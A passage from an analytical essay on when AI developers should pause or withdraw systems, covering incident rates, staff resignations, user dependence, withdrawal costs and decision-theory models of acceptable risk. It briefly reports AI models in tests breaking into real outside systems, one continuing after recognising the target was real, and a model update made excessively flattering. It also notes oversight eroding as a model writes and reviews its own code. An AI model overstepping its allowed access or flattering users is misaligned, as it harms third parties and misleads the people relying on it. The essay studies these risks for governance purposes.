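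This makes raw counts hard to use, and rates aren't much better. Anthropic's July review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in about 47,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and put the total at four, or one in about 120 million. The rate fell because Anthropic had searched the riskiest tests first and then added a huge number of records in which an intrusion was much less likely, not because the models had become safer. A developer that sets a threshold on incidents has to fix what it will search and how often, or it can lower the rate by searching more harmless records.

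It also has to decide in advance whether the cause matters. Anthropic regards its three intrusions as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The models had been told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. Anthropic's latest model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, while an older one continued in all four of its runs. People can argue for months about what such mixed results show, so a threshold that applies only when the model is to blame may take effect too late. It is safer to stop whenever a specified event occurs, such as any unauthorised access to an outside system, and determine the cause during the pause.

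### Support depends on who is watching

A project can lose support before anyone is harmed, because some of the people whose backing it needs can see trouble coming. How early this warning comes depends on what they know.

Staff usually know the most about their company's AI work. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), Robinson called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

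Two resignations from companies of this size are weak statistical evidence, since people leave for many reasons and a departing critic may be wrong. But Robinson's resignation is more informative than most, because whoever leads the writing of safety reports sees evidence that the public gets only in summary. A resignation like this is a reason to check what the person saw, ideally through an interview conducted by someone outside the management chain. It would be a poor trigger for an automatic pause, because any senior employee could then force one by leaving.

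If the most worried employees resign, the next internal survey will show more confidence even though nothing has become safer. The remaining staff resemble Mueller's core of committed supporters on a smaller scale. A company can partly correct for this by counting the people who have left as well as those who remain.

Objections from staff who stay are more useful than resignations because they arrive earlier and the staff are still there to explain them. Someone who only counted resignations would have missed two signs in the case of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra model. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the model's rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. In *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, an earlier Axios report on the pause, Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, described real concern among researchers that the problem was older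 and more widespread than they had first thought.

The public knows much less about any particular model. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development. These figures reflect feelings about AI in general and would be much the same whether the next release was safe or dangerous, so a developer can't use them to decide when to stop.

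Public disapproval also doesn't stop anything by itself. Wiblin estimates that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the voter backlash in the November 2026 elections. A strong AI law would still need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives to override a presidential veto, and Wiblin doubts that those votes exist. Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation did the most to build support in Congress for action. If that is right, opinion about AI depends more on particular events than Mueller found opinion about wars did. Political support would also depend on what has become public, so Anthropic's intrusions in April could not affect Congress until someone found them.

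Investors have reacted less than the headlines might suggest. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, after the three intrusions, the false tip and Coxon's resignation. It was the largest initial public offering on record. Axios reports that some earlier investors had wanted the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down the warnings about AI, while another considered them credible. Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler's account of war would predict roughly this reaction. METR had just found that Anthropic's progress was speeding up, and investors who expect success can tolerate many incidents, especially when other people suffer the damage.

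A fall in support, particularly among people who have seen the evidence, is worth investigating. A developer can learn very little from steady support, which may mean that the system is safe, that nobody has found the problem yet, or that its supporters are making money from it.

### Strong support can block a reversal

Users' support can even make stopping harder. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which people had used for more than a year, from the ChatGPT menu without warning. Users protested immediately. Some said the change had disrupted their work, and others had come to treat the old model as a friend or confidant. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that paying users could have GPT-4o back.

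OpenAI had not withdrawn GPT-4o for safety reasons, so the episode doesn't prove that it would have given in to users if the model had been dangerous. If OpenAI had explained the danger, many users would have accepted the explanation. But users would have been just as attached to the model, and some would have suspected that the danger was an excuse to cut costs.

An earlier reversal was much easier. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the same model excessively flattering, and began withdrawing the update within days. Few people had grown used to the new version, and they could go back to the old one. By August, the model had become part of people's routines. The difference suggests that a developer should check a release most thoroughly in its first days, while users will still tolerate a rollback.

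The case also shows that a fault can increase users' support for a system. Many of the people who wanted GPT-4o back valued its warmth, and the fault in April had been too much agreeableness. A system that flatters its users, or makes them rely on it emotionally, will probably do well in satisfaction surveys. A developer that treated those surveys as evidence of safety could mistake a worsening fault for an improvement.

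OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to the company. Because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that may still be several hundred thousand people. Waiting for most users to stop choosing the model made the withdrawal easier, but it took six months, longer than a developer facing a serious danger would have.

Before a release, a developer can ask who would object to a withdrawal and what they would need instead. It can tell users from the start that a version is temporary, and keep the previous version available so they can return to it. It can also write into its stop threshold that complaints about losing a system aren't a reason to keep it running, though they may be a reason to withdraw it gradually.

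### Exposure can warn before anything goes wrong

A developer can measure exposure on the first day, before anyone has suffered harm or complained. The developer also controls much of its exposure by deciding how many users to admit and what the system may do. These are good reasons to prefer exposure as the early warning, and to set thresholds on it even when no problems have been recorded.

It helps to count separately the users who have no working alternative, and to ask how long each of them would need to find one. The total number of users is the easiest part to count, but it can be misleading, because a million people who use a chatbot for recipes can switch to another the same day, while a hospital that uses it to assign beds may need months.

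To measure access rights, the developer lists what the system can read, change, spend or run without a person's approval. The list should show what the system can reach in practice, which may be more than anyone intended. Anthropic and its testing partner both believed that the test machines behind the July findings had no internet access, so a list based on their plans would have put the exposure of outside organisations at zero. Anthropic says it would have helped to check every route to the internet before the tests began. For any access list, someone likewise has to test what the system can reach.

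Even an accurate list can understate exposure, since a system can reach others through the ones it has access to. In one of the three incidents, a security company was breached although the model had not targeted it and had no information that it existed. Exposure in such cases includes everyone connected to anything the system can access, and nobody can count them precisely. Keeping access narrow is more reliable than trying to trace where broad access might lead.

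Dependence is the hardest part to measure because it builds up through ordinary convenience. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes it in unusual detail. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company launched a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

The percentage alone doesn't show how hard it would be to work without Claude. Anthropic's engineers wrote nearly all their own code less than two years earlier, and many of them presumably still could. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code, not their quality. If the company withdrew Claude now, it might return to roughly its old pace of writing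 code.

But its codebase would have changed, and engineers would have to maintain a large amount of code that none of them had written. One employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one type of error, more than anyone would want to check by hand. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years.

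An automated Claude reviewer also checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before Anthropic merges it. Anthropic found that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which is a good reason to use it. But withdrawing Claude would remove both the main writer of the code and one of its reviewers. If Anthropic withdrew Claude because it no longer trusted the model, engineers would have to recheck code that Claude had both written and approved.

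Anthropic's staff also correct Claude or take over from it less often than they used to. Its success rate on the company's most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Staff have less to correct as the model improves, so oversight can decline without anyone deciding to reduce it.

Exposure indicates how bad a failure would be and how hard it would be to reverse, but developers need tests and incidents to judge how likely one is. A threshold that stopped every project with many users would stop useful, low-risk ones such as spellcheckers. It makes sense to limit exposure when tests are weak or unfinished, and to relax the limit as the evidence improves. For example, a developer might let an agent read company files for a month before allowing it to change them, and require any team to try working without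 the agent before relying on it completely.

### When the cost of withdrawing exceeds the reserves

A project becomes irrecoverable when it no longer has enough reserves to withdraw. Reserves are anything it would use to withdraw, such as money, staff time, an older system that still works and customers' patience. Losses and falling support use up these reserves, and exposure increases the amount needed to withdraw.

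Elsewhere in *On War*, Clausewitz describes a battle in similar terms. The two armies slowly wear each other down, and the commanders pay most attention to how many fresh troops each side has left. Lost ground matters more as a sign of damage than for its own sake. Once the line of retreat is in danger and the reserves are barely enough to protect it, the commander has to withdraw in good order or risk losing everything.

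Suppose an AI project starts with reserves of 100 units, and incidents, repairs and lost goodwill use up 8 units a month. Withdrawal would take 20 units at the start, and this amount grows by 15% a month as more people come to depend on the system. After *n* months, the reserves are 100 − 8*n* and withdrawal takes 20 × 1.15^*n*. The table also shows the results for 30% monthly growth.

| Month | Reserves left | Cost of withdrawing at 15% growth | Cost of withdrawing at 30% growth |
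|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 92 | 23 | 26 |
| 2 | 84 | 26 | 34 |
| 3 | 76 | 30 | 44 |
| 4 | 68 | 35 | 57 |
| 5 | 60 | 40 | 74 |
| 6 | 52 | 46 | 97 |
| 7 | 44 | 53 | 125 |

At 15% growth, month 6 is the last month when the project can afford to exit, with reserves of 52. At 30% growth, it is month 4, with reserves of 68. The project does not look desperate at that point in either case. A manager who had promised to withdraw once half the reserves were gone would act in month 7, which is too late in both cases.

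Faster losses can shorten the time just as much. If the project used up 16 a month and the cost of withdrawing grew by 15%, the last month to exit would again be month 4. But reserves would have fallen to 36 by then, and most managers would have noticed. When exposure shortens the time, reserves fall as slowly as before, so managers can't tell from them that the last chance to exit is near.

Limiting exposure also gives the developer more time to decide. If the developer in the 30% case stopped adding users and access rights at the end of month 3, and this held the cost of withdrawing at 44, it could still afford to leave in month 7, gaining three months without withdrawing anything. But the calculation assumes that withdrawal is immediate. If it took two months, the developer would have to begin by month 4 at the slower growth rate and by month 2 at the faster one.

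The growth rates in the example are invented but not absurd. If Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was 3% in February 2025, it grew by about 25% a month on average to reach 80% by May 2026. The disruption from withdrawing Claude may have grown at a different rate. The share can't exceed 100%, but dependence can keep deepening after the share reaches that limit, as people forget how the older code works.

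The bigger simplification is the assumption that reserves always fall. Anthropic's financial reserves have risen enormously, but $81 billion can't quickly provide engineers who understand code they didn't write, and it can't restore an older system that nobody has maintained. A developer should therefore compare each kind of reserve with the part of the withdrawal that needs it, because the scarcest reserve sets the deadline, however large the others are.

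Clausewitz thought that a defeated general usually foresees the result some time before retreating. The general hopes for one more change of luck because battles occasionally turn around, and people who are losing are often tempted to gamble. At Waterloo, Napoleon committed his last reserve to a battle he had already lost, and had nothing left to cover the retreat. A developer can guard against this by setting aside in advance the staff, money and older systems that a withdrawal would need, and not counting them as available to keep the project going.

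## Work out how much risk justifies stopping

A developer that can see danger growing still has to decide how much is too much. It can use decision theory to set that level, by comparing the benefits of the next step with the losses it might cause.

### The break-even rule

In its simplest form, the rule is to continue for another period only if the benefit of that period exceeds the chance of disaster during it multiplied by the loss. If *B* is the benefit, *L* the loss and *p* the chance of disaster, the developer should continue if:

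*B* > *p* × *L*

The break-even chance is therefore *B*/*L*. For example, a system that earns $1 million a month and could cause a $500 million disaster breaks even at a monthly risk of 1 in 500.

This assumes the developer keeps the benefit even if the disaster happens. If the disaster wipes out the benefit too, the break-even chance is *B*/(*B* + *L*). The difference is small when the loss is much larger than the benefit. For a benefit of 10 and a loss of 100, the break-even chance falls from 10% to 9.1%.

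The developer has to repeat the comparison every period. A system that gains new access rights each month may become more dangerous while its monthly benefit stays the same, so continuing the project may be justified in March but not in June.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. If a company would bear only 20 of those 100 units of loss, its own break-even chance is 10/30, or 33%. It could apply the rule honestly to its own gains and losses and still accept more than three times as much risk as would make sense for everyone affected.

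### Why money already spent doesn't count

The rule leaves out money already spent because that money is gone either way. Suppose a developer has spent 50 on training a model. If launching it is worth 1.2 on average, the developer ends up at −48.8 by launching and −50 by giving up. If launching is worth −1, the developer ends up at −51 by launching and still at −50 by giving up. In both cases the better choice is the same as if the training had been free, though experiments show that people find this hard to accept.

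The assets a developer has already paid for may still matter, because a trained model it can use for something else has value, and so do chips it can resell.

Past harm is sunk in the same sense. Stopping won't recover the $10 million that an incident cost last month, so that loss is not in itself a reason to stop. But the incident may show that *p* is higher than the developer thought.

### The value of waiting

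So far the choice has been between continuing and giving up. Pausing is a third option, and economists worked out in the 1970s when it is best. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area, such as by flooding a valley behind a dam. If people flood the valley and later discover that it was worth more untouched, they can't restore it, but if they leave it alone, they can still build the dam later. Arrow and Fisher showed that this asymmetry counts against building now, even for someone who cares only about average results.

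In the same year, Claude Henry similarly concluded that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average make irreversible choices too readily, because the average leaves out the benefit of being able to respond to new information.

Economists call this benefit option value, which is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gave a well-known example in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, but next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now is worth $600 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable.

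Waiting makes sense here because the firm can't get its money back and will soon know the price. It should build at once if it could resell the factory for what it paid. If it would learn nothing by waiting, the delay would only lose it a year's income. In AI, the case for waiting is strongest before publishing a model's weights, which nobody can reverse, and weaker before a small trial that the developer can quickly end.

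### What a pause has to teach

In this example, a launch is worth 10 if the system is safe and −100 if it is unsafe. A pause halves the benefit, so a safe launch afterwards is worth only 5. The numbers here and in the table are illustrative.

If the chance that the system is unsafe is 5%, launching now is worth 95% of 10 minus 5% of 100, or 4.5. Pausing for a perfect test is worth 95% of 5, or 4.75, because the developer never launches an unsafe system. Pausing is better by only 0.25, and if the test misses more than one unsafe system in 20, launching now is better.

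| Chance that the system is unsafe | Value of launching now | Value of pausing for a perfect test | Share of unsafe systems the test must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 | 4.9 | No test is good enough |
| 5% | 4.5 | 4.75 | 95% |
| 8% | 1.2 | 4.6 | 58% |
| 10% | −1 | 4.5 | 55% |
| 20% | −12 | 4 | 80% |

At 8%, a much weaker test justifies the pause. At 10% and above, launching now loses on average, so the pause has to be worth more than abandonment, which is worth 0. The weakest test is enough at the break-even chance of 9.1%, where it needs to catch only half the unsafe systems. A pause is therefore easiest to justify when the decision is close. If the system is almost certainly safe, or very likely to be unsafe, only an excellent test could improve the developer's decision.

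False alarms also affect whether a test is worth waiting for. At a 5% risk, even a test that catches every unsafe system isn't worth the wait if it wrongly rejects more than about 5% of safe ones. At an 8% risk, such a test could wrongly reject almost three-quarters of safe systems and still be better than launching now.

Below the break-even chance, the test must catch at least this share of unsafe systems, where *k* is the share of the benefit that the pause forfeits:

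*k* × *B* × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *L*)

Half the benefit is a lot to lose. If a model would be useful for a year, a two-week pause like the one OpenAI made in 2026 would lose only about 4%. With a 5% risk and the other numbers unchanged, the test would need to catch only about 7% of unsafe systems, so a short pause can be worthwhile even with a mediocre test.

The value of a pause comes from what the developer learns and repairs during it. If the developer in the example pauses, learns nothing and launches anyway, the result is worth −0.25, compared with 4.5 for launching immediately. The developer has no reason to wait for information that could not change its decision, so before pausing it should write down what it wants to find out and which answers would lead it to launch, repair or abandon the system.

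### How quickly to adopt a risky technology

Economists have applied the same reasoning to AI as a whole. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, it does more harm the more capable it has become, and some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back.

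In this model, a sector should switch once the immediate gain from switching exceeds the expected irreversible loss. That loss is the chance that the disaster happens now, multiplied by the chance that the sector can't switch back and by the lasting harm of being stuck with the new technology. A sector that could always switch back would lose nothing by trying the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one.

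Waiting has option value because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is disastrous. In the numerical example, that chance starts at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. A disaster would cost between one and five times the output of each sector using the technology, and half of those sectors couldn't switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%.

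If a disaster would do more harm than the technology does good, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. The possible harm grows with the technology's capability. And when benefits keep growing, most of them lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of the total. If the harm would be smaller than the good, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

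Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about their results, and the 40 and 60 years are not forecasts. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so switching gains nothing at first. On these numbers, no sector should switch for about 18 years in the slower case and nine in the faster one. Early use would be easier to justify for an AI system that is already much better than what it replaces. The model also can't handle improvement faster than its discount rate of 4% a year, so it doesn't cover the rapid growth many people expect from AI.

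Another assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely the technology spreads. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that if people discover harms only through real use, faster adoption is generally better, because society finds the problems sooner and can respond.

That is a good argument for a limited release over a pause when the faults are ones like wrong refunds or biased hiring advice, which laboratory tests may never reproduce. It fails for dangers that people would discover only through a catastrophe. A developer deciding how to learn about a risk should ask how much harm the first real-world failure would cause.

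### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs faster economic growth against the chance that AI kills everyone. In the simpler of its two models, consumption rises by 10% each year that people use AI, and each of those years carries a fixed risk of extinction. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. Another year of AI is then worth having only if the annual risk is below 10% divided by six, or about 1.7%.

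The same break-even rule applies here, and the answer changes sharply around the break-even point. If the annual risk is 2%, people should never start using the AI. If it is 1%, they should start, but how long they continue depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, people should continue for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. They stop because they now value life more and further growth less.

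In the second model, AI poses a one-time risk of extinction when it is adopted, and may also help people live longer. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting if the alternative is a world without AI in which consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
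|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a coefficient of 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk, because there is a limit to how much it can improve a life. Longer lives justify far more risk, because medicine would add years of life, which is also what extinction takes away. A person's view of AI risk may therefore depend more on whether they expect AI to cure diseases than on how much growth they expect.

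Jones says he made up the annual risks of 1% and 2%, and he doesn't claim to know whether society should stop. His model is more useful for identifying what people disagree about. Two people who accept all of its economics could still disagree about whether to use AI for 40 years or shut it down today, because one estimates the annual risk at 1% and the other at 2%.

The results are also easy to get wrong. Houlden (2024) extended *'The AI Dilemma'* to include the option of pausing, and later found that the code used for the table of best pauses had missed better solutions. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

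Developers and governments can also spend money to reduce the risk, rather than accept it or stop. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the paper's scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. The spending may not work, but a developer that compares only launching and stopping may overlook a cheaper option.

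### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) reaches much more permissive conclusions. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He points out that everyone alive today will die anyway, and that superintelligence might cure disease and ageing.

The simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it, if humanity survives, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years. Launching raises life expectancy if the chance of survival multiplied by 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk of extinction below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33%.

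Those limits are so high partly because the calculation leaves out the option of waiting. When Bostrom adds safety work that makes a later launch less dangerous, a pause often becomes worthwhile. With a starting risk of 20%, the best delay is about eight months if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, and 2.6 years if it halves the risk every year. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, launching immediately is best.

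A launch that is well timed by this standard can still be extremely dangerous. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives an example that discounts the future and allows for some risk aversion. The risk starts at 50% and falls each year by a tenth of its current level, and the best plan is to wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until the system exists and then pause before deploying it fully, because researchers can learn more from the real system than from its predecessors. In his main scenarios, he assumes that safety work goes very fast for the first 3.6 months after the system is ready and fairly fast for another year. The best pause often turns out to be exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, when these periods end, so the lengths largely reflect that assumption. The advice to pause late is sounder, but it only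 works if the developer can still stop at that stage.

The assumed death rate also shortens the delay. To give people an average of 40 more years of life, Bostrom assumes that one in 40 die each year from the start. The paper's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year, less than a third of that rate. Using 0.75% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the delay from eight months to about 11 years. Eleven years is too long, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but eight months is probably much too short.

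Bostrom also adds imperfect safety tests, so the launch date depends on the evidence instead of being fixed in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about five years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15% to 17%. People are still better off on average, because systems that pass don't have to wait for a date that suits the worst ones. This supports tying stop thresholds to test results instead of pausing for a fixed length of time.

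### Whose lives count

All of Bostrom's results count only people alive now. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity would otherwise keep its present size for another 10,000 years, and that superintelligence would lengthen only the lives of people alive today. If future people's lives count equally, the 97% limit falls to about 12%. It falls to 1.3% if humanity would otherwise last 100,000 years, and to 0.14% if it would last a million.

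Jones similarly finds that if AI doesn't lengthen lives and the future counts almost as much as the present, the acceptable risk approaches zero. But if AI halves the death rate, valuing the future more can push the acceptable risk above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. Caring about the future therefore favours caution only if future people could get AI's main benefits without the gamble.

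Some critics find Bostrom's starting point unacceptable. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Others noted that counting only people's own years of life ignores their wish for their children to be happy and the world to continue. Bostrom replied that he was examining one component of a more plausible view, not giving a complete judgment. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

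Bostrom has also argued for the opposite priority. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, by the research group Forethought, an earlier paper of his said that a utilitarian who counts all possible future people should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Forethought rejects that view too, and argues that other ways of improving the far future can be just as valuable.

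People alive today would also disagree about how much risk to accept. Someone who is old or seriously ill has less to lose from an early launch and may not survive a long delay, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait. A developer or government that picks one acceptable level of risk therefore makes a moral choice for people who disagree, and should say whose lives it counted.

### Delay can also be irreversible

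A pause doesn't always keep both options open, though the case for waiting assumes that it does. A patient who dies during a two-year delay can't benefit from a cure that arrives afterwards. Bostrom adds that a short pause may become a permanent ban, or that a pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. Competitors may carry on during the pause. Chips and algorithms may also keep improving, so that AI advances in a more dangerous leap when the pause ends.

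The calculation should include these losses as well as those from launching. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, and that isn't always the pause. But most of Bostrom's examples concern long or badly designed halts imposed on a whole industry. A developer that delays one release by a month, keeps its staff and saves the weights can usually reverse the delay. A pause lasting decades needs much stronger evidence, because it also closes off options.

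### When the probabilities are guesses

There are no past superintelligence launches from which to calculate the risk of a new one. Critics therefore object that multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss only makes the guess look scientific.

The break-even chance is still useful, because a developer can calculate it without knowing the actual risk. If the break-even chance is 9%, disagreement between experts affects the decision when credible estimates of the risk run from 1% to 20%, but not when they are all below 1%.

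Suppose two equally credible experts put the risk at 1% and 20%. The average is 10.5%, so in the earlier illustration launching now is worth −1.55. If a pause could show which expert was right, the developer would launch if the risk was 1% and abandon the project if it was 20%, and the pause would be worth about 2. The pause is valuable because the experts disagree. If nothing can settle the disagreement, the decision depends on the average, and one high estimate can outweigh several reassuring ones.

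Others would replace the calculation with the precautionary principle. Under the mild form that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio environmental summit, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger forms require anyone who wants to proceed to prove that doing so is safe.

An article in Business and Finance links this principle to the open letter of March 2023, in which more than 1,000 researchers and executives, including Acemoglu, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No discernible pause followed. The letter suggested that labs use the time to agree on safety protocols, but it didn't tie the minimum length of the pause to what they needed to learn.

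The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that the strong precautionary principle forbids everything, since precautions carry risks too. Halting a medical AI system, for example, may lead to deaths. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered this kind of objection by limiting the principle to cases where people have no reliable probabilities, the alternatives to the cautious option could end in an unacceptable outcome, and people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. In those cases, he argued, they should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

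For advanced AI, we lack reliable probabilities and most people find extinction unacceptable, so the dispute is over the gains. Someone who expects AI mainly to make rich countries richer can reasonably apply Gardiner's rule, but someone who expects it to cure ageing can't, because the cautious option would mean giving up something they care about enormously.

Another reply is to let companies go ahead and make them pay for any harm. Gans finds that in many cases liability after the fact works better than restrictions in advance. But according to research that Gans cites, patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Liability also can't deter a company from risking a loss far larger than it could pay, so it is a poor substitute for a stop threshold where catastrophe is possible.

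### Losses without a limit

If the possible loss is infinite, the break-even chance is zero and no benefit can justify any risk. The economist Martin Weitzman raised a related problem about climate change in 2009. Even if every possible loss is finite, the expected loss can be infinite when the chances of larger and larger losses shrink too slowly.

This argument counts against stopping as much as for it, because a pause might slightly raise the chance of extinction from a pandemic that better AI would have prevented. Both choices then have an infinite expected loss, so the rule can't be used to choose between them.

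One approach is to compare the chance of the worst outcome if we launch with the chance if we wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. A delay makes sense as long as safety work reduces total risk faster than waiting adds to it. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors would accept even higher risks.

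Another approach is to treat extinction as an enormous but finite loss, as Jones does by discounting the future and capping how good a life can be. That makes the calculation possible, but the answer depends on the discount rate, and many philosophers see no reason why a life should matter less because it comes later.

A government can also set an absolute limit on risk, which developers can't override by promising a larger benefit. The Seoul commitments suggest this approach by referring to risks that would be intolerable. An absolute limit also gives some protection to people who never agreed to take the risk. But someone still has to justify the number, and it must cover the total risk over time. Fifty releases that each carry an independent 1% risk of disaster create a 39% chance of at least one.

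A limit can supplement the break-even rule by ruling out some risks before anyone weighs harms against benefits. In the earlier illustration, a limit of 1% would forbid a launch with an estimated risk of 5%, even though the launch would be worth 4.5 on average. If the true risk were 15%, it would be worth −6.5. The stricter limit is a sensible precaution when the estimate comes from a company that wants to launch and nobody has been able to check its past estimates against results.

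## Turn the risk level into triggers that can be tested

A developer that has decided how much risk to accept has to translate that level into something testers can observe, such as a test score or a number of failures, because it can't measure a model's risk directly. It also has to decide how much evidence justifies a stop, because tests for rare failures seldom produce clear results.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

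Some industries state their limits as probabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. At that limit, a fleet flying 10 million hours a year would average one such failure a century. In the British nuclear industry, regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

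Many industries combine two limits in this way. When the risk is between the limits, operators must keep reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. This rule prevents an operator from doing nothing more once the risk is just below the upper limit, though critics find it vague.

Engineers estimate how often an aircraft will fail by working out how its parts could fail and combining the probabilities, rather than by testing it for a billion hours. If two independent control systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says that a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors was the first to apply such methods on a large scale.

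The calculation only works if engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues think the method suits language models poorly, because the models work in open-ended settings, their decisions are hard to interpret and their wrong answers can look right. Multiplying failure probabilities is also misleading when the parts share a weakness. A developer that uses one copy of a model to check another can't assume they will rarely fail together, since both may make the same mistake.

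### Use the risk limit to set the capability limit

Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers use a risk threshold to help set their capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They favor using both because risk thresholds are better founded but capability thresholds are easier to test.

To turn a risk level into testable triggers, the developer decides how much risk of a given harm it will tolerate, maps the ways the model could lead to that harm, and then finds the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit.

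Suppose a developer will let its model raise the yearly chance of a successful attack on a power grid by at most 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that twenty groups attempt such an attack each year, and the developer's safeguards prevent 90% of them from getting real help from the model. The model may then raise the chance of success of each of the two remaining groups by at most 1 in 2,000. If an attack has five stages and a group without the model completes each stage 10% of the time, its chance of completing all five is 1 in 100,000. The developer stays within its limit if a group with the model completes each stage no more than about 22% of the time.

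Testers can measure that by giving volunteers the model and a simulated network and counting how many complete each stage. The table shows how the limit changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption (illustration) | Highest acceptable success rate per stage |
|---|---|
| 20 groups, safeguards fail for one in ten | 22% |
| 200 groups, safeguards fail for one in ten | 14% |
| 20 groups, safeguards fail for one in 100 | 35% |

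A tenfold error in the number of attackers changes the limit only from 22% to 14%, so even a rough estimate of risk can produce a usable test. But the calculation assumes that the stages are independent. If a group that manages the first stage can usually manage the rest, the true chance of a complete attack is much higher than the result of multiplying the stages' probabilities, and a 22% limit is far too lenient.

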